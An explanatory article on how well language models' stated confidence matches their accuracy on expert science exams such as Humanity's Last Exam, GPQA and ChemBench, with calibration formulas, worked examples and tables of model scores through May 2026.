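# Calibration error of language models on expert-level science benchmarks

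## What does it mean for a model to be well calibrated on a science exam?

Calibration is the agreement between how sure someone says they are and how often they are right. If a weather service is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. To test the calibration of large language models, researchers ask a model to state its confidence in each exam answer as a percentage, then compare those percentages with how often its answers are correct. On the hardest exams, written by specialists in each field, most models' stated confidence has been far higher than their accuracy.

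One of these exams is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions released in 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question on how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone in the tendon of a hummingbird's tail muscle. The sample is printed without its answer, so the replies here are hypothetical. Suppose one model gives a wrong number and states 95% confidence, while another gives the same wrong number and states 10%.

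Both replies get no marks, but the first does more harm because "95%" gives an anatomist a reason not to look the matter up or ask someone else, as they would after reading "10%". *MSQA* (2026), a study of questions about local cultures, argues that users could discount unreliable answers if models signalled their doubts reliably. The models in that study mostly did not, and accuracy stayed between 20% and 50% even where they reported more than 90% confidence. Readers cannot be counted on to correct for this, since *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people rely too heavily on overconfident models. It also found that answers from two Llama models were about equally accurate whether the wording was emphatic or hesitant.

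The explanation that comes with a model's answer does little to protect readers from error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of real responses to the exam, includes a chemistry question about the identity of three reaction products. GPT-5 Pro described a route through an azlactone (a ring-shaped intermediate) and matched three compounds to the spectra, but its answer was wrong. Someone who needs to ask a model such a question is unlikely to spot the mistake unaided. Kevin Jablonka, a chemist at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, told Körner in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* that wrong answers delivered with conviction can cause trouble in sensitive areas of research.

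### The basic terms

The *reference answer* is the answer that an exam's makers count as correct. It can itself be wrong. *Accuracy* is the share of questions on which a model's answer matches the reference answer. *Verbalized confidence* is the probability of being right, from 0% to 100%, that a model writes next to its answer when someone asks for it. (Researchers can also work out a confidence figure without asking, for instance from repeated attempts at the same question.)

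A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state this as a condition on probabilities. Given that the model's confidence is *p*, the chance that its answer is correct must also be *p*. No real model meets this condition exactly, so researchers measure how far a model falls short of it.

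A single answer therefore cannot be well or badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong, and the hummingbird answer might be one of those. Showing that a model is poorly calibrated requires many such answers. If it gave two hundred answers at 95% confidence, ten wrong answers would match that confidence, while 150 would show that the model is severely overconfident.

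A model is *overconfident* when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, as when it averages 80% confidence but gets 30% of the questions right. It is *underconfident* when its average confidence is lower than its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on several question sets and found them overconfident in logical reasoning but, with one exception, consistently underconfident on SciQ, a set of science questions on which they did very well. Overconfidence therefore depends on the exam as well as the model.

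The public leaderboard for HLE, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is similar to its accuracy. This definition is weaker than the one above. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to fifty answers and 10% to fifty others, and gets five of the first fifty right and forty-five of the second. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, but anyone who relied on its confidence figures would trust the wrong half of its answers. A model that gave 50% confidence to all hundred answers and got fifty right would meet even the stricter definition, but its confidence figures would not help anyone choose which answers to check.

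### Three exams

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI built HLE with questions from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. To attract questions, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options, and the rest require a short exact answer, such as a number or a name. Around 14% require the model to read an image as well as text.

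The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the HLE paper that appeared in *Nature*, break the questions down by field:

| Field | Share of HLE questions |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% |
| Computer science and artificial intelligence | 10% |
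| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
| Other | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |

Physics, chemistry, biology and medicine together make up 27% of HLE's questions, so an overall HLE score reflects mathematics more than natural science. A figure for chemistry alone is based on roughly 175 questions.

Before a contributor could submit a question, an automatic check tested it on the leading models of 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could pass with one correct reply, since a model may pick the right letter by luck. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine the questions, and in a second round organisers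 and expert reviewers chose which to keep.

That left 2,700 public questions. The organisers paid members of the public to report errors, removed questions that a web search could easily answer, and added some replacements from a reserve. By April 2025 they had settled on 2,500 questions. A separate version, HLE-Rolling, has kept changing since then, with corrections from outside experts and harder questions replacing some easy ones, so its scores are not interchangeable with scores on the original exam.

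The entry check kept only questions that models had failed, so the models of 2024 were bound to do badly. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design. The scores are above zero mainly because models do not give the same reply every time, and a model that failed a question at the check may answer it correctly later. Selecting questions this way also makes the exam a severe test of confidence, so some of the measured overconfidence may come from the exam rather than the models.

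GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), by David Rein and seven colleagues, has 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right, while skilled non-experts got 34% with web access and more than half an hour per question on average. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts did not. The top model in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now scores 96.3%.

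ChemBench, from Jablonka's group in Jena, has more than 2,700 questions, mostly multiple choice, that follow typical chemistry curricula and range from organic to analytical chemistry. The group had 19 chemists answer questions from the set because, as *Behind the ChemBench Paper* recounts, it could not tell whether a score of 50% or 80% would be impressive. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reported that, in the first results, models outperformed the chemists but could not judge their own performance accurately.

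The answer format affects what confidence a model should state when it has no idea of the answer. The *GPQA* page in the documentation for Inspect, the British government's testing software, includes a sample question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The task is to choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist clearly tell the states apart. By the uncertainty principle, the energy of the shorter-lived state is uncertain by a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, so only the largest option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is large enough. A model that can do this calculation should state a confidence near 100%, while one that can't should state 25%, because it still has one chance in four of guessing correctly. In a sample question from HLE, the task is to translate an inscription from a Roman tombstone with no options to choose from, so a blind guess deserves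 a confidence close to zero.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

On HLE every model gets the same instruction, which lays out the reply in three fields:

- **Explanation:** the reasoning behind the answer.
- **Answer:** the final answer by itself.
- **Confidence:** a score between 0% and 100% for that answer.

Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then judges the answer by comparing it with the reference answer, under instructions not to attempt the problem. It also extracts the confidence score, or records 100% if it finds none. A model that omits its confidence score is therefore recorded as certain, which on an exam this hard makes it look more overconfident than its response indicates.

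The instruction does not define the confidence score. The examiners chose to read it as a probability, which is reasonable because the percentage would otherwise be of little use. But if a model's 90% means no more than "fairly sure" does in ordinary speech, the examiners still compare it against nine right answers in ten. Scale Labs publishes the calibration error and calls it an important measure, but ranks models by accuracy, so reporting lower confidence does not raise a model's place on the leaderboard.

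### Better self-knowledge or more right answers

Models now answer far more HLE questions correctly than they did in early 2025, and the leading ones have smaller calibration errors than the first models tested. Higher accuracy alone can lower an overconfident model's calibration error, so the smaller errors don't show that models have become better at estimating whether their answers are correct.

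A model might state 90% confidence in every answer. If it gets 5% of the questions right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 85 percentage points. If a successor also states 90% every time but gets 50% right, the gap shrinks to 40 points. A third model that states 90% every time and gets 90% right would have no gap and would count as perfectly calibrated on that exam, even though its confidence is the same for questions it can answer and questions it can't. The gap would return on a harder exam, where the model would still state 90% but get fewer questions right.

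Real models have come close to this. Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in steps) from late 2024 and early 2025 on five question sets, including GPQA, and compared each model's accuracy on each set with its calibration error. Error was low where accuracy was high, and for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking the correlation was −1, a perfect straight line. Confidence was typically above 85%, often on wrong answers too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, with a correlation of −0.69. Mei and colleagues consider a correlation near zero ideal, because a model that could tell when it was likely to be wrong would be about as well calibrated on a hard set as on an easy one. Five question sets are few for a correlation, and the study compares exams rather than older and newer models, but in both cases calibration error falls as accuracy rises if the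 model's confidence stays high.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that larger models tended to have higher accuracy and lower calibration error, and took this as a sign that the lower error came mainly from the higher accuracy. The models included small ones such as OPT-1.3b, and the researchers computed confidence instead of asking the models to state it, so the result does not carry over directly to the confidence that today's largest models state with their HLE answers.

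If newer models do judge their answers better, their confidence should drop on the questions they get wrong but not on the rest. Two models with equal accuracy could then have very different calibration errors. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, answers with higher confidence were much more likely to be correct across the question sets. But on a set with four levels of difficulty, confidence changed too little as the questions got harder.

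## How is the calibration figure computed, and how should it be read?

HLE's evaluators combine a model's 2,500 answers and confidence scores into one number, the calibration error. In the first results from Phan and colleagues, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89 and an accuracy of 2.7%. The meaning of such a number depends on which data go into it and what information is lost in the calculation.

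### From replies to one number

The judge, o3-mini, fills in a fixed form for each reply, copying out the final answer or writing "None" if it finds none. It accepts small deviations in numerical answers. It should also accept equivalent expressions, and Phan and colleagues show it accepting a ratio of cotangents for a formula written in cosines. It marks an answer wrong for any other inconsistency or ambiguity. Scale Labs notes that a different judge model or prompt could change some marks in borderline cases.

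Counting a missing confidence figure as 100% biases the calibration error upwards on HLE. On an easy exam, it could make a model look better calibrated than it is, since 100% would be close to its actual accuracy. Because "None" does not match the reference answer, a refusal without a confidence figure counts as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. Applied literally, these rules would give a model that replied "I don't know" to every question a calibration error of 100, the worst possible. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test with four-option questions, penalises such replies less by assigning a random answer and 25% confidence to any unreadable reply or refusal. Its designers did not want to drop these replies, because that would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

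The scoring program then sorts the answers from least to most confident and splits them into groups of about 100, or 25 groups for the full exam. For each group, it finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. If a hundred answers average 92% confidence and eight are right, the gap is 84 percentage points. The program squares the gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root to get the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error.

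This method comes from research on image recognition. Phan and colleagues credit their implementation to *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training image classifiers. An earlier paper, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), already used groups of about 100 because confidence values are not spread evenly over the scale. Dividing the scale into equal widths would leave some groups crowded and others almost empty. An image classifier computes its confidence to many decimal places, but a language model mostly writes round numbers. Sorting a language model's answers by confidence therefore produces long runs of ties, and two answers with 95% confidence can land in different groups.

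### The formulas and a worked example

Let *N* be the number of answers, *pᵢ* the confidence in answer *i* as a fraction between 0 and 1, and *yᵢ* the mark, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Two of the measures need nothing else:

Mean gap = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

The mean gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive for an overconfident model. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Squaring prevents the differences on right and wrong answers from cancelling out.

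Two more measures need groups. Let *wₖ* be the share of all answers that fall in group *k*, *cₖ* their average confidence and *aₖ* their accuracy:

Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σₖ *wₖ* |*cₖ* − *aₖ*|

RMS calibration error = √[ Σₖ *wₖ* (*cₖ* − *aₖ*)² ]

ECE averages the sizes of the gaps, while RMS error gives extra weight to large ones. If half the answers have no gap and the other half have a gap of 40 points, ECE is 20 points and RMS error is about 28.

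The last measure concerns discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and write *p*₊ and *p*₋ for the confidence in each:

AUROC = P(*p*₊ > *p*₋) + ½ P(*p*₊ = *p*₋)

A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence does not separate them.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions as follows:

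| Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 300 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 500 | 95% | 50% | 45 points |

The model's average confidence is 83.5% and its accuracy is 43%, so the mean gap is 40.5 points. The ECE is the same, since 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 45 = 40.5. The RMS error is the square root of the weighted average of the squared gaps. That average is 0.2 × 900 + 0.3 × 1,600 + 0.5 × 2,025 = 1,672.5, so the RMS error is 40.9 points.

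For the Brier score, a right answer at 60% confidence contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and a wrong one contributes 0.6² = 0.36. In the first group, 30% of the answers are right, so the average is 0.300. The other two groups average 0.400 and 0.4525, and the weighted average of all three is 0.406.

Now keep the same answers and change only the confidence figures:

| Confidence stated for the three sets of answers | Mean gap | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
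|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80%, 95% (as before) | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40.9 | 0.406 | 0.58 |
| 20%, 40%, 55% (each 40 points lower) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 0.242 | 0.58 |
| 43%, 43%, 43% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| 30%, 40%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.239 | 0.58 |

Subtracting 40 percentage points from every stated confidence cuts the RMS calibration error from 40.9 to 5.7. The model could do this by learning only that the exam is hard, not which of its answers are wrong, so the AUROC stays the same. Stating 43% confidence for every answer brings the calibration error to 0 and the Brier score to 0.245, but the confidence then doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

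*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a constant to show how much calibration depends on the set of questions. On an exam of only questions the model gets wrong, the same 43% would give an error of 43 points instead of 0.

Calibration error is a poor measure of how often a model makes things up. Phan and colleagues call confident wrong answers on HLE a sign of confabulation or hallucination, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects with two extreme cases. A model that invents every answer and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0, while one that answers everything correctly but also states 0% confidence has an error of 100.

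### What the error implies about average confidence

Published tables often give a model's accuracy and RMS error without its average confidence. The two figures nevertheless put a ceiling on it.

Call the gap in each group *gₖ* = *cₖ* − *aₖ*. The mean gap is the weighted average of these gaps, with their signs. ECE is the weighted average of their sizes, so it cannot be smaller. RMS error cannot be smaller than ECE, because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. Hence

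mean gap ≤ ECE ≤ RMS error.

The difference between the two ends depends on how much the gaps vary from group to group:

RMS error² = mean gap² + variance of the gaps.

In the worked example, 1,672.5 = 1,640.25 + 32.25. So if the calculation covers every group, average confidence is at most accuracy plus RMS error. GPT-4o's average confidence on HLE should be no higher than about 92% (2.7 + 89).

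If the model is overconfident in every group, which is likely when it gets so few questions right, the RMS error can be used to calculate a minimum for its average confidence. No gap between confidence and accuracy can exceed 1, so squaring a gap never enlarges it, and the mean gap is at least the square of the RMS error. For GPT-4o, that square is 0.89², or 0.79. Adding the model's accuracy puts its average confidence at 82% or more.

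Neither ECE nor RMS error shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) re-examined a released model whose documentation gave an ECE of 0.213 in a context that suggested overconfidence. The size was about right, but the model was underconfident, with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 77%. Because it was underconfident in every group, ECE equalled the gap between those two averages however the answers were grouped. On HLE, the direction is rarely in doubt when accuracy is low, but an error of 20 from a model that gets half the questions right could reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence.

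### A mismatch in the published figures

In some of HLE's own figures, the calibration error is smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study for Scale AI, reports that o1 has an average confidence of 93%, an accuracy of 8.0% and a calibration error of 83. The gap is 85 points, so the RMS error over all groups should be at least 85.

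The other three models in the study show the same pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Mean gap | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34.7 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 58.9 | 57 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 82.6 | 80 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 85.0 | 83 |

Rounding could account for o3's shortfall but not for the others.

Han and colleagues also replaced each model's confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100, which allows a second check because theory predicts the result. If confidence has nothing to do with the answer, accuracy is the same figure *a* at every confidence level *c*. The squared error is then the average of (*c* − *a*)² over all values of *c* from 0 to 1. That average equals the variance of *c*, which is 1/12 for evenly spread numbers, plus the squared distance between the average confidence of ½ and the accuracy:

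RMS error of random confidence = √[ 1/12 + (½ − *a*)² ]

Random confidence values would give an error of 29 points at 50% accuracy and 51 points at o1's 8%. o1's actual error is far higher, even though random values are easy to beat. At 8% accuracy, stating 50% every time would give an error of 42 points, and stating 0% every time would give 8. For o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and o1, the formula predicts errors of 41, 43, 47 and 51 points, while Han and colleagues report 36, 39, 42 and 45. These figures do not depend on the confidence the models stated, so a mistake in recording average confidence cannot explain them.

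One possible cause is that the program leaves out the last group, which holds the most confident answers, but still divides by the total number of answers. If there are 25 groups with roughly equal gaps, this would lower o1's error from 85 to 85 × √(24/25), or 83, as reported. It would lower the prediction for o1's random numbers only from 51 to 48, about half of the way to the reported 45. This explanation remains a conjecture, and the formula in *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same line of work, sums over every group.

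If the conjecture is right, the omission changes the reported error only slightly for the worst-calibrated models, but potentially more for the best. Leaving out one group in 25 can lower the squared error by at most 0.04, so a reported 83 could mean a true figure of up to 85, and a reported 20 could mean up to 28. The missing answers would also be the ones users are most inclined to trust. For now, it is sensible to allow a few points either way when working out average confidence from a published error.

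### How grouping changes the result

Even when calculated correctly, the ECE depends on how the examiner groups answers by confidence. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 90% confidence and gets them all right, then gives 500 at 100% confidence and gets 80% of them right. A single group covering 90% to 100% has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, so the ECE is 5 points. Splitting the group at 95% produces gaps of 10 points in one direction and 20 in the other, so the ECE is 15 points.

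Language models are prone to this effect because they give so few different confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the model mostly gave values such as 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 equal-width groups to 20 changed the model's ECE by up to about 13% in relative terms.

Merging groups of answers can lower the RMS error but never raise it, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. With all the answers in one group, the error equals the size of the mean gap, which is 40.5 points in the worked example. With one answer per group, the error is 64 points, the square root of the Brier score. Any figure between these depends partly on how the examiner chooses to group the answers.

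Much of the rise towards 64 is due to chance. In a group of *n* answers with a true accuracy of *a*, chance adds about *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* to the average squared gap. A perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time would therefore show an error of about 5 points in groups of 100. The model that states 43% for everything would also show about 5 under HLE's procedure, because the program would split its identical figures into ten groups with slightly different accuracies. The table shows 0 for this model because it treats equal figures as one group. Chance has little effect on large errors, so the 40.9 in the worked example would become about 41.

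Smaller groups make the chance component larger. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 proof problems from theoretical computer science, uses HLE's measure with a target group size of 40. At that size, a perfectly calibrated model could show an error of 8 points. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites HLE for its RMS error but uses 20 groups of equal width. So figures with the same name are not always comparable, especially when the errors are small.

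Some evidence supports HLE's way of grouping. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared methods for correcting an image classifier's confidence and checked whether their ranking held when the number of groups changed. The average rank correlation was 0.59 when groups adapted to the spread of confidence values and 0.37 when they had equal widths. The paper therefore recommends adaptive groups, though its results do not show how well these groups handle the long runs of identical confidence values that language models produce.

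### The case for the Brier score

Some researchers avoid the problem by using the Brier score, which needs no groups. It also gives a model a reason to be honest about each answer. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term does not depend on *p*, so the model does best by stating *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) contrasts it with ECE, which a model can push towards zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score as their main measure and also reported the mean gap to show the direction of the error.

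As *AugMix* notes, the Brier score is the square of the RMS calibration error plus a second term called refinement, the average of *a*(1 − *a*) over the groups. This is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. In the worked example, the two terms are 0.167 and 0.239, giving a Brier score of 0.406. Refinement is small when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as they are when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model stated 43% confidence for every answer, the first term would disappear, but refinement would rise to 0.245 because confidence would no longer distinguish the three groups.

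ECE and the Brier score can rank real methods differently. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, after a statistical correction, with answer consistency, the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer. The models got 28% of the 842 questions right. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, mainly because it stayed close to that 28%, but it was less useful for finding mistakes. Answer consistency was twice as good at separating high-accuracy questions from low-accuracy ones, as measured by the reduction in refinement, and had the lowest Brier score of the methods tested.

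*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) raises the main objection to the Brier score, which is that it mixes accuracy with calibration. A model that always states its own accuracy *a* as its confidence gets a score of *a*(1 − *a*). That is 0.245 at 43% accuracy but 0.074 at 8%, so a weak model that can't tell which of its answers are right can get a better (lower) score than a much stronger one. The score also falls as accuracy approaches 100%, so a new model may improve on its predecessor's score just by answering more questions correctly.

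A fairer comparison is between each model's Brier score and *a*(1 − *a*), the score it would get by giving its accuracy *a* as its confidence in every answer. In the worked example, the Brier score is 0.406 and the baseline is 0.245, so the model's stated confidences score worse than that constant would. Its AUROC of 0.58 shows that they still carry a little information about which answers are right, and lowering them all by 40 points would bring the Brier score just below the baseline.

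## Has calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam narrowed, or has only accuracy risen?

Calibration error on HLE has roughly halved since the exam came out. In Phan and colleagues' results, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 all had errors above 80. In May 2026, the highest-scoring models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had errors between 38 and 51. Most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, because average confidence across the field has hardly changed. Confidence is clearly lower than in 2024 for OpenAI's models, however, and slightly higher for Google's.

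A model's *implied confidence* is the sum of its accuracy and its calibration error. This sum is close to the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident by much the same amount at every level of confidence. GPT-5 got 25.3% of the questions right with a calibration error of 50 percentage points, so its average confidence was probably about 75%.

For the four OpenAI models in Han and colleagues' study, the sum is one to three points below the published average confidence, which is consistent with the mismatch in HLE's published errors.

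Implied confidence could be further off for newer models. Suppose GPT-5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 points on half its answers and by 70 points on the other half. Its calibration error would still be 50, since √[(10² + 70²)/2] = 50, but the average gap would be 40 points and its average confidence 65%. A model that has begun to give higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones may well have gaps this uneven. Implied confidence may therefore overstate the stated confidence of the best recent models, and a small fall in it could correspond to a larger fall in the confidence they state.

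### Scores from GPT-4o to the models of 2026

The table lists models roughly in order of release. "All" means the full exam, and "text" means only the questions without images.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| o1 | All | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
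| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| o3 | All | 20.3% | 34 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | All | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | All | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text | 40.4% | 56 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Text | 30.0% | 55 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | Text | 33.4% | 45 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text | 39.0% | 40 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | All | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
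| GPT-5.4 Pro | All | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |

Most of the full-exam scores come from Scale AI's tests. Its August 2025 leaderboard lists the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Wikipedia's article on the exam reproduces Scale's scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as of 1 May 2026, and an earlier version of the article has those for GPT-5 Pro and the full-exam run of Claude Opus 4.6 as of 18 February.

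The text-only scores come from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the exam that tested eight models and tabulated scores for seven, with the unrevised questions as a baseline. The team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and its calibration figures follow the official HLE code. The team ran each question five times with each developer's recommended settings and averaged the results. Scale instead sets the temperature to 0 where it can, so that a model picks the most likely next piece of text each time. The paper's text and table disagree by up to about one point on some of the accuracy gains after the audit, so the scores are best read as accurate to about a point.

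Claude Opus 4.6 appears twice in the table. Its accuracy is 4.5 points higher on the text-only questions than on the full set, and its calibration error is 6 points lower. About 86% of HLE's questions have no image, so if images were the only difference between the runs, Opus 4.6 would have got only 7% of the image questions right. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro gives a more believable 25%, using the 38.3% accuracy reported in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, an article for general readers. So different settings probably explain part of the difference for Opus.

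The implied confidence of Opus 4.6, however, is almost the same in both runs, at 79% and 80%. This is limited evidence because it comes from one model, but it suggests that changing the question set affects accuracy and calibration error far more than a model's stated confidence. The text-only rows are therefore a better guide to changes in confidence than to changes in calibration error.

### How much of the fall comes from accuracy

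Because implied confidence is accuracy plus error, any change in error splits exactly into two parts:

fall in error = rise in accuracy + fall in implied confidence.

Calibration error fell by 39 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Accuracy rose by about 23 points and implied confidence fell by about 16, so higher accuracy accounts for nearly 60% of the drop. In the table, a negative number in the last column means implied confidence rose, which alone would have increased the error.

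| Developer | Models compared | Fall in error | Part from higher accuracy | Part from lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 39 | 23 | 16 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro | 12 | 19 | −7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 32 | 36 | −4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7 | 37 | 32 | 5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark | 33 | 35 | −2 |
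| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-0528 to DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-Thinking to Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 12 | 15 | −3 |

The DeepSeek and Alibaba comparisons use text-only scores for both models, but Scale tested the older model in each pair and Zhai and colleagues tested the newer one. The Google comparison uses a text-only score for one model and a full-exam score for the other. Parts of two or three points are too small to mean much.

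OpenAI's models lowered their stated confidence, but almost all of the drop came between o1 and o3, and GPT-5 partly reversed it. Implied confidence was 92% for GPT-4o, 91% for o1, 54% for o3 and 75% for GPT-5. GPT-5 answered five points more of the exam correctly than o3, but its calibration error was 16 points higher, so a comparison starting at o3 would suggest that OpenAI's calibration had got worse. However, o3 is a poor baseline, because its error of 34 points was barely below the 36 that Han and colleagues got by assigning random confidence figures to the same answers.

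Since GPT-5, the improvement in calibration error has come entirely from higher accuracy. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, successive versions of the same premium tier, have implied confidences of 81% and 82%. Accuracy rose by 13 points between them, and the error fell by 11. Not every OpenAI model of 2025 had this lower confidence. In Scale's text-only scores from August of that year, which Wikipedia also lists, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had 15.5% accuracy and an error of 76, for an implied confidence of 91%, the same as o1's.

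The implied confidence of Google's models has risen from 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94%, 96% and then 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is close to the maximum. A model that got 46.4% of the questions right and stated 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 54, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 51. Calibration error has fallen 37 points because Google's models have become far more accurate, but there is no sign in these scores that they express more doubt about difficult questions than they did in 2024. Measurement noise doesn't account for this. Scale's published score for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed by only half a point of accuracy and one point of error between February and May 2026.

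Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting point for Anthropic's models, had a calibration error of 88%, lower than its rivals. The cleanest comparison of two generations of any developer's models is between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Zhai and colleagues tested on the same questions under the same conditions. Calibration error fell by 15 points, 9 because accuracy rose and 6 because confidence fell. Opus 4.7 did not continue the trend on Scale's tests, where its calibration error was a point higher than Opus 4.6's and its accuracy was 1.8 points higher, a difference within the margin of error.

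DeepSeek is the only developer besides OpenAI whose models show a large drop in implied confidence, from 92% to 81%. The drop accounts for half of the improvement in DeepSeek's calibration error, and it is probably real, because it is larger than the differences between set-ups seen for Opus 4.6. Implied confidence rose from 93% to 96% for Alibaba's models, from 89% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 91% (Muse Spark) for Meta's, and from 87% (Kimi K2) to 91% (Kimi K2.5) for Moonshot AI's. The text-only run of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast by Zhai and colleagues gives 93%, a level typical of 2024.

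A perfectly calibrated model's average confidence would rise by exactly as much as its accuracy, so a flat or rising average is not in itself a fault. It helps to compare a model's average doubt (100% minus its confidence) with its error rate. GPT-4o was wrong on 97% of the questions, so its doubt should have averaged 97%, but it averaged about 8%, roughly a twelfth of that.

| Model | Share of answers wrong | Implied doubt | Doubt expressed as a share of doubt warranted |
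|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 7% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 25% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 56% | 18% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 17% | 26% |
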